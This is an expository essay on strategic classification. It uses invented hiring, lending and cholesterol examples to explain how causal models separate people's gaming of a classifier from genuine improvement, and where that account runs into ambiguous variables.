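# The causal account of gaming and improvement in strategic classification

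## Classifiers, the people who respond to them, and causal diagrams

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects know the rule, or part of it, and change their features to get a better decision. A classifier is any rule that sorts people using recorded data, such as a bank's rule for granting loans or an employer's rule for choosing whom to interview. People who know what such a rule rewards tend to supply more of it, which sometimes makes them better at what the rule's designer cares about and sometimes only makes them better at passing. One line of work in the field tries to tell these cases apart using causal inference.

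Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use the example of a software company that filters job applicants with a classifier. Among other things, the classifier counts an applicant's open-source contributions, which are code written for software whose source anyone may read and change. Some applicants realise this and contribute more. A candidate who goes from ten contributions to thirty may or may not have become a better engineer.

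The contribution count is a feature (X), a recorded attribute of a person that the classifier may use. Engineering skill is the true outcome (Y), which the company wants to predict. The classifier's output for a person is the prediction (Ŷ), and it is also the decision when it determines who gets the interview. The designer is whoever chooses the classifier and its target. Adaptation is a neutral term for any change a person makes in response to the classifier. Improvement is adaptation that raises the true outcome, and gaming is adaptation that raises the prediction without raising the true outcome.

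Real employers do look at applicants' profiles on GitHub, a site that hosts open-source projects and displays each member's activity. *A Lot of Talk and a Badge* (2023) reports interviews in which managers and developers rated these profiles as more reliable than a plain list of skills. It also reports that employers consulted only the traces of activity they could verify quickly, which favours looking at a number over reading the code. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026), a maintainer (someone who reviews and accepts changes to a project), suspects that many newcomers now use an AI model to find a project, find a fault in it and write the fix, so that their profile looks better to recruiters.

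### The game

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turned this kind of situation into a game with two players, whom they named Jury and Contestant. Jury is the designer. She moves first and publishes a classifier f, which gives every possible set of features x either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant reads the rule and may change his features from x to some new value Δ(x). Changing costs him something, and a cost function c(x, Δ(x)) fixes how much. His payoff is the decision minus the cost,

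f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)),

and the change that makes this as large as possible is his best response. Since acceptance instead of rejection takes him from −1 to +1, he will pay anything less than 2 for it and nothing beyond that. Jury then applies her rule to the changed features, because those are the only ones she gets to see.

The designer should raise the bar to allow for applicants' responses, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, before the company published any rule, the skilled applicants were exactly those with 20 contributions or more, and that each extra contribution costs an applicant 0.2. If the company sets its bar at 20, everyone who has between 11 and 19 contributions makes enough extra ones to get in, at a cost of at most 1.8. If it sets the bar at 29, an applicant who starts at 20 can still profitably make the nine extra contributions, but one who starts at 19 would need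 ten, at a cost of 2, and doesn't try. The company then accepts exactly the people it wanted, because it has raised the bar by the number of extra contributions that applicants are willing to make. However, applicants who started between 20 and 28 must do extra work to get the same acceptance they would have had anyway. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, prove a general version of this shift for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a bar.

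Hardt and colleagues count a decision as correct when f(Δ(x)) = h(x), where h gives the true answer for the person's *original* features. This assumes that nothing Contestant does changes his true outcome, so all adaptation in this game is gaming by construction. The assumption fits their opening example. The number of books in the parental home correlates strongly with success at school, so a university might use it in admissions, and parents could then fill an attic with unread books without their child learning anything. But the assumption also covers adaptations that would teach the child something. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field by Podimata (2025), calls this the robustness perspective. It is well suited to an applicant who opens extra credit cards to lift a credit score, but poorly suited to a student who studies more to clear an admissions bar.

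The distinction between gaming and improvement is not perfectly clear even for review spam, the case Hardt and colleagues used in their experiments. On data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier when spammers gamed only a little. A spammer who rewords a message to get past a filter is still a spammer, so it seems right to hold the outcome fixed. But one of the costly changes Hardt and colleagues describe is removing the link to malicious software, and a message without that link is arguably no longer what the filter was meant to catch.

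Later work allows a person's response to the rule to change the outcome. In the notation of Shrivastava and colleagues, the older game counts an error when the decision on the changed features differs from y_x, the outcome that goes with the original features. Their own version compares the decision with y_{x^f}, the outcome that goes with the features a person has after responding to the rule f. For a single feature, where the chance of a good outcome rises with that feature, they show that the best bar is no lower than the one for people who never adapt and no higher than the one for people whose adaptation is all gaming. A company whose applicants learn by contributing may therefore not need as high a bar as it would if they were only gaming.

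Shrivastava and colleagues get this result by assuming that the observed link between features and outcomes still holds after people adapt, so that someone who moves up to 30 contributions is as likely to be skilled as the people who were already at 30. They present this as a way to avoid sorting features into causes and non-causes in advance, which takes knowledge that designers often lack. But this is still a substantial causal assumption, and whether it holds for the hiring classifier depends on why contributions and skill are correlated.

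### Two diagrams for the same applicants

Miller and colleagues point out that the link could exist because people who program well are more likely to join open-source projects, in which case skill causes contributions, or because people learn to program by doing it, in which case contributions cause skill.

A structural causal model makes such stories exact. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable's value from its causes and from unmodelled noise. In the notation of Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*,

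X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i),

where PA_i stands for the direct causes of X_i among the variables in the model, and U_i is the noise, everything else that bears on it. The sign := replaces the ordinary equals sign because the equation runs one way only: the right-hand side fixes the left. A causal diagram is the picture of such a model, with an arrow into each variable from each of its direct causes. For the hiring case the two candidate models are

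- skill → contributions: Y := U_Y and X := f(Y, U_X)
- contributions → skill: X := U_X and Y := f(X, U_Y)

A variable is a parent of another if an arrow runs directly from the first to the second. It is an ancestor if a chain of arrows, all pointing the same way, leads from the first to the second. Suppose contributions draw comments from experienced programmers, and those comments improve the contributor's skill. In the diagram contributions → comments → skill, comments are a parent of skill and contributions are an ancestor. If the diagram leaves out comments, contributions become the parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* (2018) explains that whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. For this reason, a causal feature is one that causes the true outcome directly or indirectly, while a proxy feature correlates with the true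 outcome but does not cause it.

Now take a hundred applicants, again invented, before anyone has responded to the rule.

| | Many contributions | Few contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 40 | 10 |
| Unskilled | 10 | 40 |

The first diagram accounts for this table if half of all applicants are skilled, and if 80 per cent of the skilled and 20 per cent of the unskilled contribute a lot. The second accounts for it equally well if half of the applicants contribute a lot for reasons unrelated to skill, and if 80 per cent of those applicants and 20 per cent of the others become skilled. Data on a million applicants in the same proportions would not distinguish the two diagrams any better than data on a hundred.

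An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, which replaces that variable's equation and leaves the others as they were. *Causal Models* illustrates the idea with a gas grill. If someone pours kerosene on the grill and lights it, the flame no longer depends on the gas knob. The flame still determines how the meat cooks, and the knob does not turn. In a diagram, an intervention deletes the arrows that point into the variable and keeps the arrows that point out of it.

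Suppose all fifty applicants with few contributions raise their count to "many". In the first diagram, this cuts the arrow from skill to contributions. Contributions do not appear in the equation for skill, so the number of skilled applicants stays at 50. In the second diagram, the arrow from contributions to skill remains, so each of the fifty who moved now has an 80 per cent chance of being skilled, and the expected number of skilled applicants rises from 50 to 80. In both cases the company sees a hundred people with many contributions. Shrivastava and colleagues' assumption is correct only in the second diagram.

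Applicants choose how to adapt after looking at their own features, so we need to ask what a particular person's skill would have been had she contributed more, given what she is actually like. The answer is a counterfactual outcome, the outcome a given person would have had if a variable had been set differently. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen work through a small example that fits the second diagram. Let Y := 3X + U_Y, and suppose we observe a person with X = 2 and Y = 6.5 and want to know what Y would have been with X = 1.

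1. Use the observation to work out the person's noise: 6.5 − 3 × 2 = 0.5.
2. Replace the equation for X with X := 1.
3. Recompute Y with the noise kept as it was: 3 × 1 + 0.5 = 3.5.

If we knew nothing about the person, the same intervention would give only a spread of values centred on 3. The half point comes from what we observed about this person. If the arrow had run from Y to X instead, Y would have stayed at 6.5 whatever happened to X. The causal account of gaming depends on such counterfactuals, but nobody can check them directly, because nobody observes the same person both with and without the change. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note that some critics regard counterfactuals as unscientific for that reason.

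In a third possible diagram, a love of programming causes both the contributions and the skill, with no arrow between the two. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen show that a common cause can produce the same observations as either arrow. If someone only pushes up their count of contributions, their skill doesn't change, as in the first diagram. The books in the attic presumably fit this third diagram too.

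*Causal Models* lists conditions under which the direction of an arrow can be determined from observation, for instance when the analyst knows which variable came first and has left out no common cause, or when the equations are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve. Observation does not determine the direction when the variables are yes-or-no, like those in the table, and the analyst assumes nothing about the form of the equations. An experiment would do better. The company could pick applicants at random, pay them to contribute for a year, and test everyone's skill at the end.

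For now there is testimony, and it is mixed. Lamb (2026), who maintains several data-processing projects, writes in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* that students and hobbyists used to learn the craft by contributing code and receiving comments from experienced maintainers. This is the second diagram with its middle step filled in. Lamb adds that review comments now often get what look like unedited AI-generated replies within minutes, and doubts that the people who send them learn much. Such a contribution comes close to a textbook intervention on the count, because it raises the count without drawing on the contributor's skill and, if Lamb is right, does little to improve it. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that the number of proposed changes that maintainers flagged as low-quality AI output increased in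 mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely accepted these changes, though some of the flags were based on little more than a hunch. Neither Lamb nor Vanderose tested what any contributor had learned. Most likely, the arrow from contributions to skill exists for some ways of contributing and not for others, and a classifier that only counts contributions can't distinguish them.

### The causal account

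In the account that Miller and colleagues built on these diagrams, a person improves by changing something that causes the true outcome, and games the classifier by changing something that only correlates with that outcome. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) restates this account.

In the diagram, the prediction Ŷ has an arrow into it from every feature the classifier uses, so changing any of those features can change Ŷ. The same change can affect the outcome Y only if a chain of arrows leads from that feature to Y. Góis and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose income affects whether she repays, while her level of education might predict repayment only because both reflect her family's social and economic position. In that diagram, a higher income can make her more likely to repay, but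 another diploma cannot. Someone who thinks that diplomas raise incomes would add an arrow from education to income, and would conclude that another diploma can also make her more likely to repay.

That dependence on the diagram may be one of several weaknesses in the account. "Raises the true outcome" needs a formal definition, and Miller and colleagues use an average over everyone who faces the classifier. The account also requires knowing which variable a person has changed, but an applicant who takes a programming course and then contributes more shows the same count as one who padded it. A single contribution can both teach its author something and pad the count. Practice that helps a beginner may do nothing for a veteran. A designer who keeps only causal features still has to check whether they predict as well after people respond.

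Other difficulties come from particular settings. Employers may value a degree because students learn something from it or because only able people finish one. A rejected borrower who follows the bank's advice may find that the bank has since retrained its model. A decision can cause the outcome it is supposed to predict, as when a hired engineer learns on the job, and some outcomes may not exist apart from how an institution measures them. Several lawyers and sociologists treat gaming as a judgement about whose purposes an adaptation serves, and designers may use the word for whatever they did not want. Hardt and colleagues defined gaming in 2015 as a way of gaining an "unintended advantage", which refers to the designer's intentions but not to causes.

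## Improvement as the effect of a classifier on the true outcome

To say that an adaptation raises the true outcome, we need to know what people do in response to the classifier and what their outcomes would have been if they had done nothing. Miller and colleagues therefore define improvement using a model of how people choose and a causal model of how their choices affect outcomes.

### From the rule to a person's outcome

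People choose as Contestant did in the 2015 game, in slightly different notation. An applicant with features x picks the action a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x),

where c(a; x) is the cost of moving from x to x + a, and Δ(x, f) stands for her features after this best response. The true outcome doesn't appear in her problem anywhere, so the applicant cares about her skill only insofar as it helps her to a better prediction. She doesn't have to be a perfect calculator either. The main results of Miller and colleagues hold as long as each person secures some fixed fraction of the largest net gain available to her.

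The causal model then treats her adaptation as an intervention on only the features she changes. If she takes a programming course and does nothing about her score on a coding test, the score can still go up, because the course has made her better. Miller and colleagues also require the noise terms to be independent of one another, so a common cause such as a love of programming has to appear in the diagram as a variable of its own. They write the applicant's outcome after adapting as

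Y_{X:=Δ(x,f)}({X = x}).

The subscript stands for the intervention, and the bracket for the fact that her features were x beforehand. Those features matter because they carry information about the rest of her situation. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Effects of Treatment on the Treated*, give the example of a patient with a low level of some serum in the blood, who may react differently to an increase than a patient whose level is already high. They show that in some diagrams the data are enough to work out the effect of setting a variable to a certain level, but not the effect of raising it to that level from where a particular person started. Adaptation is a change of the second kind, since it takes a person from x to x + a.

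Averaging the outcomes after adaptation over everyone who faces the classifier, and subtracting the average outcome without it, gives the improvement that the classifier induces:

I(f) = E_X E[Y_{X:=Δ(x,f)}({X = x})] − E[Y].

Each E is an average. The inner one runs over all the people who share the features x, since they can still differ in ways that nobody recorded, and the outer one runs over the different values of x. If I(f) is greater than zero, Miller and colleagues say that f incentivizes improvement. Otherwise, they say that it incentivizes gaming. They define a separate quantity for people with features x,

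I(f; x) = E[Y_{X:=Δ(x,f)}({X = x})] − E[Y | X = x],

where the last term is the average outcome of people who had those features to begin with.

We can check this with the hundred invented applicants from the previous section. Suppose the company accepts only people with many contributions, and all fifty applicants with few contributions respond by making more. If contributions cause skill, the share of skilled people among these fifty rises from 20 to 80 per cent, so I(f; few) = 0.6. The other fifty have no reason to change anything, so I(f; many) = 0. The average over both groups is I(f) = 0.3, which matches the thirty additional skilled applicants. If skill causes contributions, all three numbers are zero.

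*Strategic Adaptation to Classifiers* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019), an earlier draft of the same work, defined improvement for individuals slightly differently. It compared a person's outcome after adapting to the population average, E[Y]. By that standard, the fifty applicants who already had many contributions would count as improving even though they did nothing, because 80 per cent of them are skilled, against 50 per cent overall. Someone who worked her way up from far below average to slightly below it would count as gaming. The published version compares people with their own starting point, which is the better choice.

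### The classifier as a treatment

Miller and colleagues also write the same quantity as

I(f) = E_U[Y_{X:=Δ(x,f)}(U) − Y(U)].

U stands for all the noise in the model. Fixing it picks out one person in one set of circumstances, and the difference inside the brackets is the change in that person's outcome due to adapting. Improvement therefore has the form of a treatment effect, the average difference between people's outcomes with a treatment and the outcomes the same people would have had without it. Here the treatment is exposure to the classifier.

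The improvement I(f) is the effect of the classifier on skill, which differs from the effect of contributions on skill. Ten more contributions might greatly improve an applicant's programming, but if the rule ignores contributions or sets the bar too high to reach, nobody makes them in response to the rule and the classifier has no effect. I(f) also includes the effects of everything else the rule leads people to do, even what the designer didn't anticipate, such as giving up other ways of learning.

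Everyone in the model faces the classifier, so I(f) is what statisticians call the effect of treatment on the treated. Shpitser and Pearl illustrate this effect with a policy maker who is considering ending a job-training programme and wants to know how much less its graduates would have earned without it. She can't compare them with the general population, because the people who enrol have particular needs and qualities. For the same reason, a company can't measure I(f) by comparing applicants who raised their contribution count with applicants who didn't.

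Shpitser and Pearl give conditions under which ordinary data are enough. Suppose the company has recorded each applicant's years of experience and has good reason to think that nothing else affects both contributions and skill. Among people who already had many contributions before the rule came in, it can work out the share who are skilled at each level of experience. It then averages these shares, weighting each by how common that level is among the applicants who started with few contributions. The result is the share of those applicants who would have been skilled if they had made many contributions. A company without such data could tell a random half of its applicants about the rule and later test everyone's skill. As long as those applicants didn't tell the others, the difference in average skill would estimate I(f) without a diagram, but only for the rule it tried.

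Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020) had already used a very similar quantity in *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*. They define the gain of a rule as people's average quality after they respond to it minus their average quality before. They assume that a known function maps a person's features to her true quality. Miller and colleagues point out that this is the strongest possible causal model, since the features cause the outcome without any noise.

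### A proxy that makes people better

One might hope to skip all of this and simply read through the list of features that a classifier uses. If they are proxies, people will game it, and if they are causes, people will improve. Miller and colleagues have an example in which this goes wrong. It has three variables,

- X := U_X
- Y := X + U_Y
- Z := Y + U_Z

where the noise terms are independent draws from a standard bell curve. To give the letters a meaning, let X be how much an applicant practises, Y her skill and Z her open-source contributions. Practice causes skill, and skill causes contributions. The classifier ignores practice and uses Z itself as its prediction, so it relies entirely on a proxy.

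An applicant can change her practice by a_X and her contributions by a_Z, at a cost of

½(C11 a_X² + 2 C12 a_X a_Z + C22 a_Z²).

C11 and C22 determine the cost of each change by itself, and C12 determines how the two interact. If C12 is zero, doing more of both costs the sum of the two separate costs. If C12 is negative, it costs less than that, perhaps because people who practise a lot have half-finished code they can contribute. If C12 is positive, it costs more, perhaps because practising and contributing take up the same evenings.

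The applicant gains a_Z from her adaptation, so she maximises a_Z minus this cost. At the best choice, a little more of either change must add as much to the cost as it adds to the gain:

- for practice, C11 a_X + C12 a_Z = 0
- for contributions, C12 a_X + C22 a_Z = 1

Miller and colleagues choose the units so that C11 C22 − C12² = 1. The solution is then a_X = −C12 and a_Z = C11. Skill changes by the same amount as practice, so I(f) = −C12.

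| C11 | C12 | C22 | Change in practice | Change in contributions | Change in skill, I(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | −0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | +1.25 | +0.5 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | +1.25 | 0 |
| 1.25 | +0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | +1.25 | −0.5 |

The rule, the causal diagram, the rise in contributions, and the applicants' total cost (0.625) are the same in every row. But applicants' skill rises in the top row, stays the same in the middle row, and falls in the bottom row.

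In the top row, raising contributions by 1.25 without any change in practice would cost the applicant 0.78. Practising a bit more lowers the cost to 0.625. She practises more for this reason, and the gain in skill is a by-product. In the bottom row, practising less lowers the cost by the same amount. A classifier that uses only a proxy can produce any of these results, so we cannot tell from its features whether it induces improvement.

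The example also shows why the definition needs a counterfactual. Before the company publishes its rule, each additional unit of contributions is associated with an average of two-thirds of a unit more skill. If the company assumed, as Shrivastava and colleagues do, that this association still holds after adaptation, it would expect skill to rise by 0.83 in every row. This overestimates the change even in the top row, and in the bottom row skill falls.

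The example's costs are odd, however, because they include changes that should need no extra effort. If an applicant practises 0.5 more, her skill rises by 0.5, and her contributions should then rise by 0.5 without further effort, but the example still applies costs to the full 1.25. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) instead applies costs only to the effort people put into a feature directly, and not to the changes that effort causes in other features. If we apply the three sets of costs above to direct effort, skill rises by 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5 respectively. Practice now also raises contributions at no extra cost, so applicants do more of it even when it competes with contributing for their time. This makes the case for proxies stronger than in the original example. Skill can still fall, but only if C12 is larger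 than C22, which requires stronger competition between the two than in the bottom row.

### Features and incentives

The 2019 draft describes two less abstract cases that share this diagram. A search engine wants to rank websites by quality, which depends on how original their content is. It can't observe originality, so it counts incoming links. A website could attract links by publishing better material, but it is usually easier to buy them, and the American retailer JCPenney once bought thousands. In the other case, an online marketplace wants to predict the quality of freelancers, which depends on how much time they spend on each project. It uses ratings, which only verified employers can give. If a freelancer has no practical way of faking a rating, she has to earn it by doing better work. Links and ratings are both proxies, but websites and freelancers respond differently because links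 are easier to fake.

Miller and colleagues still recommended in that draft that designers prefer causal features, arguing that proxies are easier to change in most situations. This seems right as a rule of thumb, but some later papers make a firmer claim that depends on further assumptions. Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, divide the features that people can change into improvable ones, which affect the true outcome, and manipulable ones, which don't. They prove that if a classifier gives any weight to a manipulable feature, people will exploit it, and conclude that leaving such features out is the only way to rule out manipulation. But they also assume that changing an improvable feature never makes a manipulable one easier or harder to change. This is the middle row of the table, where C12 is zero and a rule based on a proxy doesn't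 improve skill.

The assumption isn't always plausible. Chen and colleagues themselves contrast improving one's coding skills with memorising the answers to coding problems. A person who can code presumably finds the answers much easier to memorise, so the costs of the two probably interact. Góis and colleagues, who use the same kind of counterfactual outcome as Miller and colleagues, also classify effort by the feature it goes into. Their main result on causal classifiers measures the cost of adapting by the distance between a person's old and new features, which again means that one change can't make another easier.

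The shortcut also fails in the other direction, since a classifier can use only causal features and still make people worse. Suppose that skill depends on speed and design, with Y := speed + 3 × design + noise. The company tests only speed, and the costs of changing speed and design are those in the bottom row of the table. An applicant's best response is then to gain 1 in speed and lose 0.5 in design, so her skill changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Speed does cause skill, but working on it takes time away from design, which matters more. Miller and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that rewarding employees for punctuality does not make them more productive, although it sounds plausible that it would.

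Even when all the relevant features are causes and nobody gets worse, the size of the effect depends on how many people are close enough to the bar to try for it. In an example from Haghtalab and colleagues, quality depends equally on three features, two of which the designer can see. Everyone has a value of zero on one visible feature, while values on the other are spread evenly over a wide range. If that range runs from −10 to 10 and people can move by at most 1, a bar of 1 on the feature where everyone has zero moves the whole population up. A bar on the sum of the two visible features motivates only the few people just below it and yields at most a twentieth as much improvement, even though the sum is a better guide to quality.

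Miller and colleagues prove that any method guaranteed to find a classifier that induces improvement, when one exists, would also reveal the direction of the arrows in a causal diagram. A designer therefore needs causal knowledge, but she does not need it in advance. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) show in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* that she can acquire it by publishing a series of rules and observing people's responses and outcomes.

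### What counts as gaming

The definition's weak point is the word "otherwise", which applies whenever I(f) is zero or less and so covers much more than responses that change only the prediction. If the company sets its bar at ten thousand contributions, nobody responds, so I(f) is zero and the classifier counts as incentivizing gaming. The same is true of a rule that accepts everyone. The definition also doesn't distinguish the middle row of the table of costs from the bottom row, although a company would surely want to know whether its rule is useless or harmful.

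If we separate what happens to the prediction from what happens to the outcome, there are six possibilities for an applicant to the software company.

| | Skill rises | Skill stays the same | Skill falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction rises** | Improvement: she contributes more and learns from it | Gaming: she pads her contribution count | Gaming that does harm: she pads her count in the hours when she used to practise |
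| **Prediction does not rise** | Improvement without reward: she takes a course that doesn't affect anything the rule looks at | No response, or padding that falls short of the bar | Harm without reward: she gives up practice to pad her count, and still falls short |

If gaming means raising the prediction without raising the true outcome, it covers two of these cells. The "otherwise" in the formal definition covers all four cells in which skill doesn't rise. In the model, the cells in the bottom row are mostly empty, because a person who best-responds never spends effort on a change that leaves her prediction the same. But real applicants often have only a vague idea of the rule, so some will spend months on things that the classifier doesn't reward.

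I(f) is also an average, so it can be positive even when many applicants game the classifier. Suppose a hundred unskilled applicants respond to the rule by contributing more. Twenty become skilled programmers as a result, and eighty only pad their counts. I(f) is then 0.2, so the classifier incentivizes improvement even though most of the applicants gamed it. Miller and colleagues say they use the population average for consistency with earlier research, and that their framework allows other choices. One is I(f; x), which shows whether applicants with different records respond differently. But it still averages over everyone with the same record, and the same action may help some of them and not others.

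A classifier with a positive I(f) can still work badly for its designer. In the 2019 draft's example, a bank earns 1 on every loan that is repaid and loses κ on every default. The bank gains from accepting a group of borrowers only if more than κ/(1 + κ) of them repay, which is 80 per cent when κ = 4. If some applicants reduce their debts in order to qualify, and this raises their chance of repaying from 20 to 60 per cent, their improvement is 0.4, which is large and genuine. But if the rule accepts them, the bank loses an average of 1 per loan.

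## Deciding which variable a person has changed

The causal account classifies an adaptation as gaming or improvement by which variable the person changed, so applying it requires identifying that variable. The same change can often be described in several ways, and whether it counts as gaming or improvement can depend on the description.

### Two ways to halve a ratio

Take a bank that looks at credit utilisation, the share of the credit available on a person's cards that she is currently using. A borrower owes 4,000, and her cards have a combined limit of 5,000, so her utilisation is 80 per cent. The bank accepts people at 40 per cent or below. She can get there in two ways:

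- she repays 2,000, which gives 2,000 / 5,000 = 40 per cent
- she opens new cards that add 5,000 to her limit, which gives 4,000 / 10,000 = 40 per cent

The feature changes by the same amount whether she halves her debt or opens new cards, but the effect on her ability to repay a new loan may differ, because only halving her debt reduces what she owes. As an invented example, her chance of repaying the new loan might be 60 per cent at first, rise to 75 per cent if she halves her debt, and stay at 60 per cent if she only opens cards.

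A borrower can lower her credit utilisation by paying down her balance or by opening new cards. Whether the causal account counts each response as improvement or gaming depends on how we draw the causal diagram. If utilisation has an arrow into repayment, she has changed a cause either way, and both responses count as improvement. If debt causes both utilisation and repayment, with no arrow between those two, utilisation is a proxy and both responses count as gaming. If we draw the balance and the limit as separate variables, and only the balance has an arrow into repayment, paying down the balance counts as improvement and opening cards counts as gaming.

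Miller and colleagues' measure of improvement has the same problem. It uses the outcome a person would have if her features took their new values. If utilisation is the only feature in the model, there are two such outcomes, a 75 and a 60 per cent chance of repayment.

### Setting total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, gave this problem its name. A manipulation of a variable is ambiguous when the variable's new value doesn't settle the values of the underlying variables that do the causing. Their example is total cholesterol, the sum of a kind that promotes heart disease (LDL) and a kind that protects against it (HDL). They invent these risks:

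| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In their invented population, the overall risk is 48 per cent. Setting someone's total cholesterol to medium could therefore cut her risk to 10 per cent or raise it to 80, depending on how it is set. Most people whose total is medium without any intervention have low HDL and high LDL, so the risk in that group is 61 per cent, a figure that neither way of setting the total produces.

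*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes experiments in which researchers put patients on different diets to raise or lower their total cholesterol. Some found that a higher total reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite. The results conflicted because the diets had changed the two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, in different proportions.

Spirtes and Scheines think that a researcher asked for the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium could give the whole range of effects, put probabilities on the different ways of setting it, or admit that she can't tell. A single figure would be misleading, but a randomised trial produces just that, and nothing in the trial would show that the result depended on how the doctors had changed the total. Similarly, if the software company paid randomly chosen applicants to contribute for a year and then tested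 their skill, it would learn the effect of contributing in whatever way those applicants happened to choose.

Some composite variables don't have this problem. In a second example from Spirtes and Scheines, the risk of heart disease is 30 per cent at a medium total, whichever kind of cholesterol is high. They call such an effect determinate. But total cholesterol has no determinate effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone. So whether a feature is too coarse depends on the outcome being considered.

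Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, work out the condition for weighted sums. Let a coarse variable be A = α₁A₁ + α₂A₂, and let the outcome change by β₁ for each unit of A₁ and by β₂ for each unit of A₂. An intervention that raises A by one unit moves the components by some amounts d₁ and d₂, where α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ = 1. Its effect on the outcome is

β₁d₁ + β₂d₂.

In one of their simulations, α₁ = α₂ = 1, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 2, so the effect is 2 − d₁. Raising A by 1 through the first component alone adds 1 to the outcome, and through the second alone adds 2. Raising the second by 3 while lowering the first by 2 also raises A by 1, but adds 4 to the outcome. The effect is the same for every way of raising A only if each β is the same multiple of its α.

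The condition also applies to utilisation, because the logarithm of this ratio is the logarithm of the balance minus the logarithm of the limit. Doubling a borrower's limit would have to help repayment exactly as much as halving her balance, which few lenders would believe. Tsao and colleagues make a similar point about years of education, which could have a single effect on wages only if extra time in kindergarten were worth as much as extra time in high school.

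### Well-defined interventions

Epidemiologists have had this argument about body weight. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) criticised studies of obesity and mortality for not specifying which interventions on body mass index they were comparing. They wanted such studies to meet a condition called consistency. Dong (2022) explains in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that consistency requires different ways of giving a variable some value to lead to about the same distribution of outcomes. Utilisation does not meet this condition, because the distribution of outcomes depends on how utilisation is changed.

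Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?*, objected that on this view we should stop talking about the harms of obesity and talk only about things people can manipulate, such as how much soda they drink. On Dong's reading, Pearl instead defines the effect of a variable by an ideal intervention that sets the variable and does nothing else. Real interventions also change other things, and studies that use them may disagree, but that is a measurement problem and doesn't make the effect undefined.

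This may be a good reply for body weight, but it doesn't help with utilisation. Nobody can even imagine setting the ratio to 40 per cent without changing the balance or the limit. Tsao and colleagues note that the link between a coarse variable and its components is a definition, not a causal relation, so no experiment can break it. Dong likewise concludes that even ideal interventions on total cholesterol are ambiguous.

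Dong's notion of an ideal intervention comes from the philosopher James Woodward. Such an intervention cuts a variable off from its other causes, affects the outcome only through that variable, and has no connection with anything else that affects the outcome. This definition assumes that somebody has already chosen the variables. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) objects that Woodward's theory of explanation does not effectively constrain that choice. She argues that the theory therefore either gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations or favors them far too strongly.

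Dong treats the choice as practical. Coarse variables are easier to measure and cover more cases, so it makes sense to keep them while the ambiguity is tolerable and replace them with their components when it isn't. *A Model Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* justifies variable choices by the limits of the available measurements and data, and calls this the "tyranny of availability". A bank could defend using utilisation on those grounds, because the number is easy to get and predicts repayment. But this would be a poor reason to tell a borrower who has just paid off half her debt that she gamed the system.

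### Labelling the action instead of the feature

Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, argue that it is "sometimes meaningless" to ask whether a feature is causal, because the same feature can change for very different reasons. People usually can't set a recorded feature directly, they say, and instead act on something unrecorded that affects it. In their main example, a university admits students by exam score, and a student can raise her score by studying or by hiring someone to sit the exam for her.

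The charge seems too strong for exam scores. If a clerk altered the score in the university's records, the student's ability would stay the same, so the score is a proxy and the question has a clear answer. But that answer doesn't help us judge the student, because it is the same whether she studied or cheated. The charge is fairer for utilisation, which has no effects beyond those of the balance and the limit.

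Xie and colleagues propose to label what people do. In their model a person is either qualified or unqualified, and only unqualified people have a reason to act. Each of them picks one of two actions:

- Improvement succeeds with probability q, in which case she becomes qualified and her features look like those of other qualified people. Otherwise she stays unqualified and her features get only a little better.
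- Manipulation gives her the features of a qualified person but leaves her unqualified. The designer catches it with probability ε and rejects her.

The costs of the two actions, C_I and C_M, vary randomly between people. They don't depend on how far the features move, since an impostor charges about the same whatever score results. If acceptance is worth 1, she manipulates when

(1 − q)(F_I(θ) − F₁(θ)) − ε(1 − F₁(θ)) ≥ C_M − C_I.

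Here θ is the bar, F₁(θ) is the share of qualified people who fall below it, and F_I(θ) is the share of people who tried to improve and failed who fall below it.

Suppose the classifier accepts 80 per cent of qualified people and 40 per cent of those who tried to improve and failed. Suppose also that an attempt to improve succeeds with probability q = 0.5 and the designer catches a manipulator with probability ε = 0.3. Someone who tries to improve is then accepted with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60, and someone who manipulates is accepted with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Manipulation is preferable to improvement only if its cost is at least 0.04 lower. If the designer catches only one manipulator in ten, a manipulator's chance of acceptance rises to 0.72, and manipulation is preferable unless its cost is over 0.12 higher than that of improvement.

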